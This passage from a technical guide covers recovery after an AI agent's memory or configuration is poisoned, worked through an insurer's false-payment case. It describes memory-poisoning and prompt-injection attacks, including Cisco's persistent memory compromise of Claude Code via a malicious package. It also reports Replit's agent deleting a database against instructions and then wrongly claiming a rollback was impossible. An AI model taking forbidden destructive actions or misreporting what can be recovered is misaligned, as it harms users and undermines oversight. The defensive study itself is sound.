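"Few" means 20 percent of the memory for questions and 15 percent for shopping. The 10.0 for DeepSeek is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 0.0 for the same conditions.

The method breaks down because planted entries begin to support one another. If two entries contained the false account, the agent would still pay it in a replay with either entry removed, so both would look harmless. Entries that agree with one another also no longer look like contradictions. Tan and colleagues suggest a rollback or a wider clean-up at that point. The results also depend on the 60/40 weighting. When the replays had 40 percent of the weight, 24 to 36 percent of attacks still succeeded, and when they had 80 percent, 19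 to 40 percent did. An organisation would have to find a good weighting without knowing which entries were false.

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAM, a method that lowers the influence of suspect memory entries instead of deleting them. A memory system usually represents each entry as a list of numbers and retrieves the entries closest to the current query. DREAM adds a little random noise to these numbers and looks for entries that react unusually strongly. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1, which multiplies its closeness to the query. In each round, a suspect entry's weight falls to w × e^(−λ), where λ grows with suspicion and shrinks if the entry has proved useful. With the settings that worked best on one task, a highly suspect entry with no proven use would lose about 99 percent of its weight in one round.

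The table shows the results with GPT-5.4-mini, in percent. The AgentPoison attack plants entries that take effect when a trigger phrase appears. eICU and MIMIC-III are collections of medical records, and StrategyQA is a set of questions.

| Attack and data | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100.0 | 2.1 | 70.8 | 85.0 |
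| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100.0 | 0.0 | 54.6 | 62.3 |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60.0 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 61.2 |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7 | 1.6 | 69.5 | 77.0 |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 49.1 |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8 | 12.0 | 28.5 | 58.4 |

DREAM assumes that only a small part of the memory is false. Its behaviour is also hard to predict. It combines three measures of how an entry reacts to noise. On eICU, dropping one of them raised the AgentPoison attack's success rate from 2.1 to 77.0 percent. Dropping either of the other two as well brought the rate back below 4 percent, which is hard to explain.

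Lowering a weight is easy to reverse, so it suits entries that staff only suspect. It doesn't suit the false bank account, because a search may return that entry even at a very low weight if the memory holds no other account for the garage.

A simpler idea is to ask the agent to clean its own memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, without telling the agents which entry was bad. On average, the agents removed or corrected the planted content in 86.3 percent of cases and kept all the required valid entries in 62.5 percent. They did both in only 56.1 percent, with a range of 21 to 93 percent across combinations. With the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same memory system, A-MEM, agents did both in 93 percent of cases in OpenClaw and 24 percent in Hermes, another agent program. A memory product's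 good result in one agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another. Staff could review the agent's suggested changes, but should not let it delete entries unsupervised.

### Entries marked invalid

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it, which keeps a history for later investigation. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five such systems keep these entries away from the agent. They stored an old policy that allowed something risky, such as releasing software after a single review, and a newer one that forbade it. They then asked an ordinary question and let an agent choose an action. They ran each of nine scenarios ten times with each of nine models.

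When the researchers entered the invalid policies directly, two systems, Graphiti and mem0, returned them and always ranked them above the valid ones. Graphiti returned them by default, but mem0 did so only after the researchers switched off its usual filter. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1 percent. Filtering out invalid entries before the agent read anything reduced this to 0 of 1,620. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2 percent, since the text it received did not show which fact was outdated. Checking the agent's choice afterwards reduced the rate to 18.1 percent.

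The systems did worse when they had to detect the change from plain text. Zep marked the old policy as invalid in six of the nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. The other three systems, mem0, langmem and cognee, never did. Zep does not pass the mark to the application, so the application cannot filter by it. If an employee tells the claims agent "that account is wrong, use this one", both accounts may therefore remain in its memory.

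These policies were outdated, not planted, but a false entry that staff mark as invalid could return in the same way, so it is safer to move the entry to the protected evidence store and delete it from the live memory. Staff should also be careful with software that settles conflicts by guesswork. An early version of the researchers' filter treated the order of search results as a sign of age. On a system that supplied no dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, and unsafe actions rose from 0 to 100 percent. If the insurer finds two accounts for a garage and can't tell which is right, it should stop using both until someone has asked the garage.

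### Copies and derived entries

A false entry may also lead the agent to write new ones. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems in turn by planting a single instruction in one tool's output and letting the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6-Luna across 93 task sequences, each within one area such as banking or travel.

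| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Of these, tasks that retrieved it from newer or rewritten entries | Runs in which it affected a later task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 39.7 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 18.2 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 21.9 | 14.5 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 37.7 | 38.7 |

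The fourth column matters most for repair because it shows how often deleting only the original entry would have left the instruction in the model's input. In 18 to 40 percent of the tasks that retrieved the instruction, it came at least partly from entries written or changed after the original. When the researchers adapted the instruction's wording to each memory system, these shares rose to between 37 and 63 percent.

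The systems' results differ because of how they store and retrieve text. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, whereas Graphiti keeps the full text but returns short facts extracted from it. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the instruction word for word, but its search results did not include it. Staff should therefore search the stored data directly, because questioning the agent can fail to reveal an instruction that is still there. A period without suspicious behavior is also weak evidence that the instruction is gone. After about 50 sessions of unrelated conversation, Letta stored the instruction in 96 percent of runs, but it never affected a later task.

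Staff can repair and check only the copies of the false information that they have found, so a repair that passes every check may still be incomplete. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, that one working path is enough to prove an attack, but a recovery has to cover every place from which the false information could affect the agent again. They found little evidence on repairing entries derived from a bad one. The chance of finding every copy falls quickly as the number of copies grows. If a search finds each copy with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it finds all of five copies only 59 percent of the time.

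Copies of a corrupt memory may survive in other agents' memories, search indexes, summaries, caches and backups. At the insurer, staff should label the 11:00 backup as corrupt so that no one restores it later. Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) that an agent that reads another agent's memory also picks up its hidden errors. He recommends checking data as it passes between agents, recording where every memory came from, and preparing a way to quarantine corrupt data quickly.

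The insurer can test its repair as *MemPoison* (2026) does, by deleting the entry from the store, rerunning the retrieval and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. It should repeat the six payment sessions with a simulated payment service, and test the second agent as well. It should also add a fixed rule to the payment check that refuses the false account number and alerts staff, so that if a surviving copy of the entry prompts another payment, staff find out before any money is lost.

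### Instructions and configuration

Cleaning an agent's memory is of little use if its settings put the false information back. Cisco's *Identifying and remediating a persistent memory compromise in Claude Code* (April 2026) describes an attack of this kind that Habler and his colleague Amy Chang demonstrated on Anthropic's coding agent. During installation, a malicious software package changed three things: the memory files of every project, a global setting that adds text to each of the user's prompts, and the command that starts Claude Code. The altered command switched automatic memory back on at every start, so disabling memory would not have helped. In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines of the memory files went into the system prompt, which holds the model's basic instructions. The poisoned agent advised the researchers to keep a secret key in their source code and gave no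 warning.

Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. This gives the memory files less authority, but it does not clean a computer that is already affected. To clean it, the user should close the agent, remove the package, restore the start command and global settings, and only then repair the memory files. If the memory files are repaired first, the settings could add the attacker's text to the next session. Anthropic also told Cisco that it treats the user and any script running as the user as fully trusted, and that users must vet what they install. The organisation is therefore responsible for keeping protected copies of these files.

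Instructions and configuration are usually easier to restore than memory, because they should change only when staff change them. If the insurer keeps the approved version where the agent cannot write, it can compare the current version with it and treat every difference as suspect. This comparison should cover the agent's instructions, tool list, limits and scheduled tasks. However, restoring yesterday's configuration would also restore the claims agent's permission to pay 2,000 euros at a time. The emergency restrictions should therefore be stored outside the files that staff restore, and remain in force until someone decides to lift them.

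### Models with altered weights

The forged invoice could not change the language model's weights, the billions of numbers on which its behaviour depends. But some organisations train their model further on records of the agent's work, which does change the weights. Chen, Feng and colleagues count weights among the kinds of state through which past events can influence later ones. If the insurer had trained its model on that morning's records, the model might have learned the false account, and repairing the agent's memory would not have removed it.

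If the manipulation changed the model's weights, replacing them is safer than repairing them. Staff can read and delete a memory entry, but they can't identify which weights hold a particular fact. More training might correct the answers they test and leave others unchanged. Testing is also unlikely to find a fault with a rare trigger. If one input in a million triggers the fault, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 percent chance of including one.

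To replace the model, staff obtain the original weights from the supplier and compare the file's fingerprint with the published one. They then repeat any further training with records they have checked. If the insurer doesn't know which records were used in that further training, it should use the supplier's original model until it finds out.

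## Reversing the agent's actions in outside systems

Restoring the claims agent leaves its payments, emails and record changes in place in other systems. Staff have to reverse these one by one, using the list of affected actions they traced earlier.

### What staff can reverse

Staff can undo some actions without anyone else's cooperation, which is the test of reversibility given earlier. They can offset some of the others with a new action, such as a refund for a payment. The rest are permanent, such as disclosing a secret to an outsider.

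| Action | Class | Response | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed claim record | Can be undone | Restore the old value | Decisions people made while it was wrong |
| Payment order still in a queue | Can be undone | Cancel it | A delay |
| Payment that has reached an account | Can be compensated | Ask the bank to recall it | A loss, if the money has gone |
| Email with a false statement | Can be compensated | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did in the meantime |
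| Disclosed password | Final | Replace the password | Any use of it before the change |
| Disclosed medical report | Final | Warn the customer | The disclosure |

The class of an action can change while staff are working. A queued payment order may go through, and the money is lost once the recipient withdraws it. The insurer should therefore call its bank before it corrects any claim records, although the records are easier to fix. It should then change back only the fields that the agent altered, because restoring a whole record would erase what employees have entered since.

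### Checking an agent's claim that data is lost

Staff shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them that an action is final. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, after he had told it to make no changes. Nobody had manipulated the agent, but staff recovering from an attack would also need to know whether such a deletion could be reversed. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback would not work. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback was impossible and all versions of the database were gone, but that the rollback then worked. Fortune instead reports that he recovered the data manually.

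He could have checked the agent's claim immediately. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback function that covered database changes. The documentation also warned that a rollback discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint, including a person's own edits, so anyone using it should first copy the current state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent only plans.

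A language model can make confident claims about backups without checking any, so staff should read the documentation, ask the vendor, and try the restore on a copy before accepting a loss.

### Compensation and sagas

The standard method for compensation comes from databases. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing and may lock the data involved until the transaction ends, so a transaction that lasts for hours can delay others that need the same data. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into smaller ones that take effect separately and let other work run in between. Their examples of long transactions include processing claims at an insurance company.

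A saga consists of steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, and each step that may need reversing has a compensating step Cᵢ. If the saga fails after k steps, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so the full history is either

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ or T₁, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₁.

For the claims agent, T₁ might approve a claim, T₂ pay the garage and T₃ email the customer. If T₃ fails permanently, C₂ recalls the payment and C₁ reopens the claim. But the garage may already have seen the money and ordered parts, which neither step undoes.

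Sagas were designed to handle failures, but in a manipulation every step succeeds. Because the false payments went through, no software would have started a compensation, so staff have to start it themselves and decide how far back to go. In the six affected claims, the approval was right and the garage is still owed its money. The insurer only needs to recall the six payments and send the money to the right account. Running the whole saga backwards would unnecessarily reopen six valid claims.

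Compensating steps can fail too. The recipient may have spent the money or may refuse to return it. The step may need credentials that staff revoked during containment, which is a reason to keep a separate recovery account that the agent has never used. A step can also run twice if two employees request the same refund, or it can charge the wrong party. If the insurer recovered its 9,000 euros by deducting them from the garage's next invoices, it would be charging a business that never received the money.

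The order of the steps affects how much an organisation will have to compensate for after an incident. If it puts irreversible steps last, after every check that might stop the process, it will take fewer of them wrongly.

### Why a restored agent repeats its actions

Suppose staff restore the claims agent and its invoice queue to their state at 09:00, remove the forged invoice and let the agent run. It finds 40 unpaid invoices and pays them all. As with the memory restored to 08:00, 34 of these payments, worth 51,000 euros, are duplicates. The insurer does need to make the other six, since the money now goes to the garage's real account. A correct rerun would therefore make only those six payments, but they are difficult to separate from the 34 duplicates.

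Agents also repeat actions on a smaller scale when a reply gets lost. An agent that gets no confirmation after sending a payment can't tell whether the payment failed or only the confirmation did. Wang and colleagues, who studied the 95 failed runs, cite two benchmarks from 2026 that measured this kind of repetition. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53 percent of trials. In 56 to 74 percent of LIMBO episodes, leading models repeated a write that was still in progress or had been delivered twice.

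The usual protection against duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a unique identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The server stores the key with its response, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored response without repeating the action. In LIMBO, attaching a key to every write reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 percent.

Keys work only if the retry carries the same key as the original request, and an agent may generate a new one instead. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends 500 dollars to a payee and generates a random reference for the transfer. A faulty reply from another service then crashes the agent, and the framework restores it to a point before the transfer. The agent writes the request again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new transfer. Setting the model to its least random mode doesn't solve the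 problem, because rounding differences in the graphics processors can still change the text.

The researchers tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that recognised duplicate payments by their reference. A second payment went through in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. Ten trials are few, but more would hardly change the result, because a new random reference will almost never match the old one. It is unclear how many real systems leave the reference to the model. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in all of them. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

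A restore can also bring back a used approval. In the same tests, an agent received a single-use approval, used it, and had it again after the restore. An approval service that checked only the signature accepted it the second time in both trials, but one that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. *Safe to Resume* (2026) found five ways in which checkpoints and rollbacks go wrong across five frameworks, and its demonstrations include a double payment. Records of payments and approvals therefore have to stay outside the state that staff restore.

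### Keys, effect logs and reconciliation

The insurer can fix the problem with the key by having the scaffolding compute it from facts that don't change, such as the claim number and the invoice number. The key will then be the same even if the agent words its second request differently.

Whether to include the bank account in the key is a harder choice. Including it would give the six corrected payments new keys, so they would go through after the repair, but an attacker who changed an account after a payment could then get the same invoice paid again. Leaving the account out is safer. The bank would treat the corrected payments as duplicates, and staff would have to release each one under a new key, but six releases take only a few minutes.

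An effect log covers services that don't support keys, or that forget them after a time. The program that checks the agent's tool calls can keep it as follows:

1. Before sending an action, record the key, the target and the amount as intended.
2. Send the action.
3. Record the answer, and mark the action as done or refused.

After a restore, the program looks up each action the agent requests in the log. If the action is marked as done, the program returns the recorded answer and sends nothing. If there is no entry, the action is new. If the entry is still marked as intended, the action may or may not have taken effect, so the program must check with the service before doing anything else.

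To reconcile the payments, staff compare the whole log with the bank's records. A payment in the log but not at the bank probably never went out, although staff should allow for processing delays before sending it again. A payment at the bank but not in the log is more worrying, because it means either that someone used a route that bypasses the check or that the log is incomplete. At the insurer, both lists contain the same 40 payments, including the six that staff have identified as false.

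### ACRFence and other recovery systems

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call in an effect log. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log, checking details that matter, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignoring others, such as timestamps. If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the earlier response. If they differ, it blocks the new call until someone explicitly opens a new branch of the agent's history. ACRFence also warns the agent before it tries a used credential again.

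In the insurer's case, ACRFence would stop the 34 repeated payments because they match the log, and would hold the six payments to the corrected account for approval because the recipient differs. But the researchers have tested only the failures it is meant to prevent, and not yet an implementation of ACRFence, although Wang and colleagues' comparison lists a prototype. The model that compares calls with the log could also misjudge a call or be manipulated itself. For payments, a fixed rule that compares invoice number, recipient and amount would do the same without that risk.

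Wang and colleagues compare ACRFence with several other designs from 2026. Cordon holds an agent's outward actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. If the insurer had added a one-hour delay to such an outbox, the false payments of 10:35, 11:00 and 11:25 would still have been waiting at 11:30, and staff could have cancelled these payments, worth 4,500 euros, without the bank's help. Another design rejects an action if its basis has changed since the agent proposed it. Planarian records a compensating action for each remote change and runs those actions during a rollback, which helps only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. AgentRewind restores the agent together with its working environment, but it can restore only environments that it can copy. A method for checking "execution edits" uses mathematical proofs to decide whether a restore is safe, but it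 needs a complete record of past actions.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) defines a formal contract for how an agent should stop and resume, evaluates five agent frameworks against it, and provides a fix for the component that saves checkpoints. It also describes Crab, which gives a restored agent stored responses so that it doesn't repeat completed actions.

None of these systems can reverse an action once it has reached someone else's service. Delaying an action is the only approach in the comparison that doesn't need the recipient's cooperation, but it slows service for everyone.

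### Replaying only what the attack affected

Selective re-execution produces the rerun that the insurer needs, with 6 payments instead of 40. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, developed it for single computers in a system called Retro. In normal operation Retro saves the file system periodically and logs what each program read and wrote. Once an administrator has identified the attacker's action, the repair runs like this:

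1. Replace the attacker's action with one that does nothing.
2. Return the files it changed to an earlier saved state.
3. Go through the later actions in order. Repeat legitimate changes to those files, so that they are not lost.
4. For each action that read a repaired file, compare its new input with the old one. Skip it if they are equivalent, and rerun it if they differ.
5. Treat the changed outputs of rerun actions in the same way, until no differences remain.

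The comparison in step 4 keeps the repair small. In one test, an attacker added an account to the password file, and a legitimate user, Alice, later logged in. Her login read the file, so a forward search would mark it as affected. But the login used only Alice's entry, which was the same before and after the repair, so Retro did not repair it. Retro repaired 58 processes and 75 files in that test, and 513 processes and 300 files when the researchers switched the comparison off.

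Retro repaired all ten attacks in the evaluation: two caught on a decoy machine, two that the researchers designed to be difficult, and six from earlier work. Six of the ten repairs needed no help from a user. In two others, someone had to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and in the remaining two, someone had to redo work by hand. Logging slowed the computer by 35 to 127 percent and used 4 to 150 gigabytes of storage a day. Where an effect had left the machine, Retro used compensation. For example, if a repaired program would have shown a user different text, Retro emailed the user the difference. If Retro had no compensation to apply, it paused and prompted the administrator.

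Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, extended the method to websites with a system called Warp. Administrators supply a fix for the vulnerability, without having to find the attack, and Warp reruns past requests that used the faulty code. If a request now behaves differently, it may have been an attack, and Warp repairs its consequences. Warp repaired all six attacks that the researchers staged on a wiki, but it reduced the site's throughput by 24 to 27 percent.

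Warp's speed depended on how far an attack had spread. After one attack on a site with 5,000 users, it reran 14 of 50,011 page visits in 48 seconds, while the original work had taken the server almost two and a half hours. Two other attacks, on a site with 100 users, required it to rerun every visit, which took nine to ten times as long as the original work. Warp cannot undo the disclosure of private data, but it can help identify the people affected.

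*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes the third system, Aire, which carries repairs from one web service to another. Each service repairs its own data, then sends the others messages to replace or delete past requests. Aire recovered from four attacks that the researchers constructed, and used 19 to 30 percent more processor time on one application. If another service is down, or Aire no longer has a user's credentials for it, the repair message waits. If the other service doesn't run Aire, an administrator has to take over. Each service also checks whether the sender may request a repair, since an outsider could otherwise use repair messages to alter its records.

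The insurer's bank belongs in the last category, as do most services that agents use. Aire is still a useful model inside an organisation. Repairing the claims agent's actions could include sending the second agent a message that lists exactly which entry to delete and which of its own later actions to review. If the second agent were suspended, the message could be held until it resumed.

### What an agent's varying output does to the method

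All three systems predate language model agents, and they work best when a program always gives the same output for the same input. Random numbers and the current time can change a program's output, so Warp records such values and reuses them in the rerun. Where it can't do this, it guarantees only one of many possible repaired states, which is free of the attack but may differ from the original in unrelated ways.

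An agent varies far more than a website does. If a rerun step produces different text for no reason connected with the attack, every later step that read the text appears to need a rerun as well. Suppose that m later steps read each output, and that a rerun changes the output needlessly with probability d. Each rerun then causes m × d further reruns on average, and if that number is below 1, the expected total for each rerun at the start is

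1 / (1 − m × d).

If each output has three readers, a d of 0.2 leads to an expected total of 2.5 reruns, and a d of 0.3 leads to 10. Once d reaches one third, only the length of the log limits the expected total. If the software compares outputs word for word, d will be close to 1, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

To keep the number down, the software should reuse the recorded output of every step whose input has not changed, without calling the model. When it reruns a step, it should compare the details of the resulting action, such as the account and the amount, and ignore the wording. REVISE, another system in Wang and colleagues' comparison, similarly uses recorded dependencies to recompute only the parts of an agent's work that a correction has made invalid.

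This method is easy to apply in the insurer's case because each payment has its own session and no later session reads its output. Staff repeat the six payment sessions to test the memory repair, and these sessions also produce the six proposed payments to the garage's real account. An employee checks the proposed payments against the register before releasing them. For an agent that does all its work in one long session, redoing the work would probably be quicker than repairing it.

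### The insurer's ledger

When the bank asks for the false payments back, the holder of the account has already withdrawn the first two. The bank recovers the other four. The insurer then pays the garage what it is still owed and closes the incident with this ledger:

| Entry | Payments | Paid out (euros) | Returned (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payments, left alone | 34 | 51,000 | 0 |
| False payments from 10:10 to 11:25, recalled | 4 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
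| False payments at 09:20 and 09:45, lost | 2 | 3,000 | 0 |
| New payments to the garage's real account | 6 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 69,000 | 6,000 |

The insurer has paid out 63,000 euros net for repairs worth 60,000, so it has lost 3,000. Each line in the ledger needs evidence from outside the agent, such as a bank statement or the garage's receipt. A recall that the bank has only agreed to attempt stays pending until the money arrives.

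## Running with reduced autonomy and returning authority in stages

Invoices keep arriving at about 16 an hour while the insurer's staff trace the manipulation and repair the agent's memory. The insurer therefore needs a reduced mode, in which the claims agent has less authority and people or simpler software do the rest of the work. Later, someone has to decide when the agent may make payments on its own again.

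### Four reduced modes

People can do the agent's work by hand, or a program with fixed rules can handle the simple cases. The agent can also stay in use with less authority. It can read and answer questions without changing anything, or prepare drafts that take effect only when a person approves them. The capacities below assume that an employee needs five minutes to make a payment by hand and two minutes to check a draft.

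| Mode | At the insurer | Capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human processing | Staff read each invoice and pay the account in the register | 12 payments an hour per person | Needs trained staff with working logins |
| Fixed rules | A program pays if the claim is open and the account matches the register | Very high for invoices that match | Anything unusual goes to people |
| Read-only agent | The agent summarises claims for the staff who pay | Slightly above human processing | Staff may trust a wrong summary |
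| Approved drafts | The agent prepares payments and an employee releases each one | 30 payments an hour per person | Staff may approve without checking |

A reduced mode shouldn't depend on the part that failed. If the fixed-rule program took account numbers from the claims agent's memory, it would pay the false account faster than the agent did. For the same reason, a fresh copy of the agent with an empty memory should prepare the drafts until staff finish the repair.

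Approval helps only if the employee compares the account with the register, and even then people can miss a mismatch. If an unrepaired agent drafted 2.4 false payments an hour and the employee missed one in ten, the insurer would still lose 360 euros an hour. A program can compare the account numbers without errors from fatigue, which leaves the employee to judge whether the repair and its price look right.

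An organisation has to choose its reduced-autonomy modes before an incident. Saul (2026), the Amazon responder who spoke at NIST's workshop, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree that lists what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. He also wants them to document how each AI system degrades and where a compromise could look like normal behaviour.

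### Recovery objectives

Organisations usually set two targets for recovery. The recovery time objective is the longest time a service may be unavailable. The recovery point objective is the largest acceptable loss of data, measured as a length of time. With a recovery point objective of one hour, an organisation may lose no more than the last hour's data, so it needs a backup at least every hour.

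It helps to set two recovery time objectives for an agent, one for resuming the work in some form and one for restoring the agent's authority. The insurer might allow one hour for the first and three weeks for the second. If it sets a single one-hour target for "the claims service", staff may feel they have to put the agent back to work before testing it.

The recovery point objective assumes that the newest backup is usable. After a manipulation, only backups from before it began are clean. If b is the interval between backups and t_detect is the time from the manipulation to its detection, the data at risk can cover a period as long as

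b + t_detect.

The insurer made a backup every three hours and took two and a half hours to detect the manipulation, so the gap between its last clean backup and detection could have been up to five and a half hours. The actual gap was three and a half hours, from the 08:00 backup to 11:30. Even continuous backups would have shortened it by only an hour. The insurer still lost no valid entries, because staff recovered all 12 from the snapshot of the corrupted memory. Saving the damaged state can therefore help an organisation meet an objective that its clean backups can't.

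### Fallbacks that nobody has tested

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA) CI Fortify initiative helps operators of critical infrastructure keep a "minimum viable set of operations" going during an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing* quotes Matthew Rogers, a CISA expert on industrial control systems, who said that operators can't know whether an untested plan works and that short, isolated tests can give a false impression. His warning also applies well to AI agents, though he was not talking about them, because few employees may remember how to do a job after an agent has done it for a year.

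Suppose the insurer plans for two employees to take over payments half an hour after the agent stops. Together they can make 24 payments an hour. When they start, 8 invoices are waiting, and since they process 8 more an hour than arrive, they catch up in one hour. But nobody has tested the plan, and when the agent stops, both employees find that their logins to the payment service have expired. Payments resume after four hours instead of half an hour. By then 64 invoices are waiting, and it takes another eight hours to catch up.

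In general, if work arrives at a rate λ and people can process it at a higher rate μ, a fallback that starts after t hours needs

λ × t / (μ − λ)

hours to clear the backlog. At the insurer this comes to 2t, so every hour of delay adds two hours of catching up. With only one employee, who makes 12 payments an hour, the backlog would grow until the agent returned. A test with five invoices would reveal the expired logins but not the shortage of staff, which is the kind of false impression Rogers had in mind.

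### Machines that cannot simply stop

Machines that can't safely pause need a fallback that is already running before it is needed. A payment can wait an hour, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a chemical reactor may keep heating up after its controller stops sending commands.

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design for this called the Simplex architecture. It pairs a complex controller, which performs better but which nobody can completely verify, with a simple one that engineers can prove will keep the machine safe starting from any state within a certain region. A small piece of decision logic lets the complex controller run while the machine stays inside that region, and switches to the simple one before the machine can leave it. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older Boeing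 747.

Let R be a set of safe states from which the simple controller keeps the machine safe. For each command from the complex controller, the decision logic computes which states the machine could be in at the next step and accepts the command only if all of them lie in R. Otherwise the simple controller takes over while the machine is still in R. The guarantee doesn't depend on the complex controller, so it would hold even if an outsider had manipulated that controller, although Sha was mainly concerned with software faults.

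Suppose a language model steers a warehouse cart towards a wall at 2 metres per second. The cart can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs v²/2 = 2 metres to stop. If the decision logic waited until the wall was 2 metres away, it might act too late, because it checks only every half second and the model can accelerate the cart at 1 metre per second squared between checks. By the next check, the cart could have moved 1.125 metres and reached 2.5 metres per second, at which speed it needs 3.125 metres to stop. The logic therefore has to refuse the acceleration and let the simple controller brake once the wall is less than 1.125 + 3.125 = 4.25 metres away.

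An operator can also narrow where a machine may work. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets, Fortune reported. The same kind of restriction would suit a manipulated machine if its fault appeared only in some settings, though nobody had manipulated Waymo's cars.

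### Recovering from false sensor data

Simplex relies on correct information about the machine's state. If a manipulated sensor reports that a wall is 10 metres away when it is 3, the decision logic will accept commands that it should refuse.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues addressed this problem in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations* (2020). Once a detector raises the alarm, their method discards the sensor data that may be false and estimates the machine's current state from the last trusted state and the commands sent since then. It then calculates how soon the machine could become unsafe and computes a series of commands that brings it to a safe target before that deadline, without passing through an unsafe state. To be fast enough, the method uses a simplified linear model of the machine. The guarantee holds only if the real machine deviates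 from this model by no more than a fixed amount.

Suppose the cart is an estimated 6 metres from the wall, and the estimate may be off by 0.1 metres for each second since the last trusted reading. If detection took 5 seconds, the wall may be only 5.5 metres away. The cart needs 2 metres to stop and moves at 2 metres per second, so it must start braking within (5.5 − 2)/2 = 1.75 seconds. If detection took 20 seconds, the wall may be only 4 metres away, which leaves 1 second. Slow detection leaves less time to brake because the machine moves on false data for longer and the recovery has to allow for a larger error.

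Stopping safely may not be enough for a drone that also has to stay below a certain altitude or outside a restricted area. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) trained a recovery controller, SpecGuard, to respect such limits while under attack. It recovered in 92 percent of cases on simulated and real vehicles, about twice the rate of earlier methods, and added about 15 percent to the computing load on the real vehicles. Because SpecGuard learned its behaviour through trial and error, it lacks the kind of proof that supports Sha's simple controller, so it would be better suited as a first response than as a last resort.

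### Tests before an agent resumes

The *Key Practices* that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 contain the most detailed official advice on restarting an agent. The ten voluntary practices span five stages, from preparation to reporting, and practice 7 covers recovery. According to the National Law Review's summary, operators should rebuild from verified versions of the model's weights, scaffolding, container images and tool settings, and fix or report any vulnerability the agent exploited. Before the restart, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms, permission limits and list of permitted outside addresses work. They should then check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Finally, they should document the decision to resume and the residual risk they accept, and write an incident report.

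If an incident happens during a model's training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour that led to it or make similar behaviour harder to detect later. An organisation that only rents a model can ignore this, unless it trains the model further on its own records.

Operators should also pause agents similar to the one in the incident, which at the insurer means the second agent. They need a policy for shutting agents down when the monitors fail or someone tampers with them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that work should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

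The replay in practice 7 can mean either of two tests, and the insurer needs both. In the first, staff send the six recorded payment calls to the repaired payment check, with no live payment service behind it, and see whether it rejects them. One run is enough because the check follows fixed rules. In the second, staff replay the payment sessions to test the memory repair, which takes many runs because the agent's output varies.

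In both tests, staff should use the original invoice as well as invoices with other false accounts, other garages and other wording. A rule that blocks only the original false account number would pass an exact replay but miss a later forgery that names a different account.

After these tests, the agent does a limited trial with real work and then receives wider permissions. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the five-country guidance from May 2026 recommends introducing agents in increments and reassessing them continuously. That advice was for new agents, but an agent that has just paid 9,000 euros to a stranger needs at least as much care.

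### Developers and affected companies

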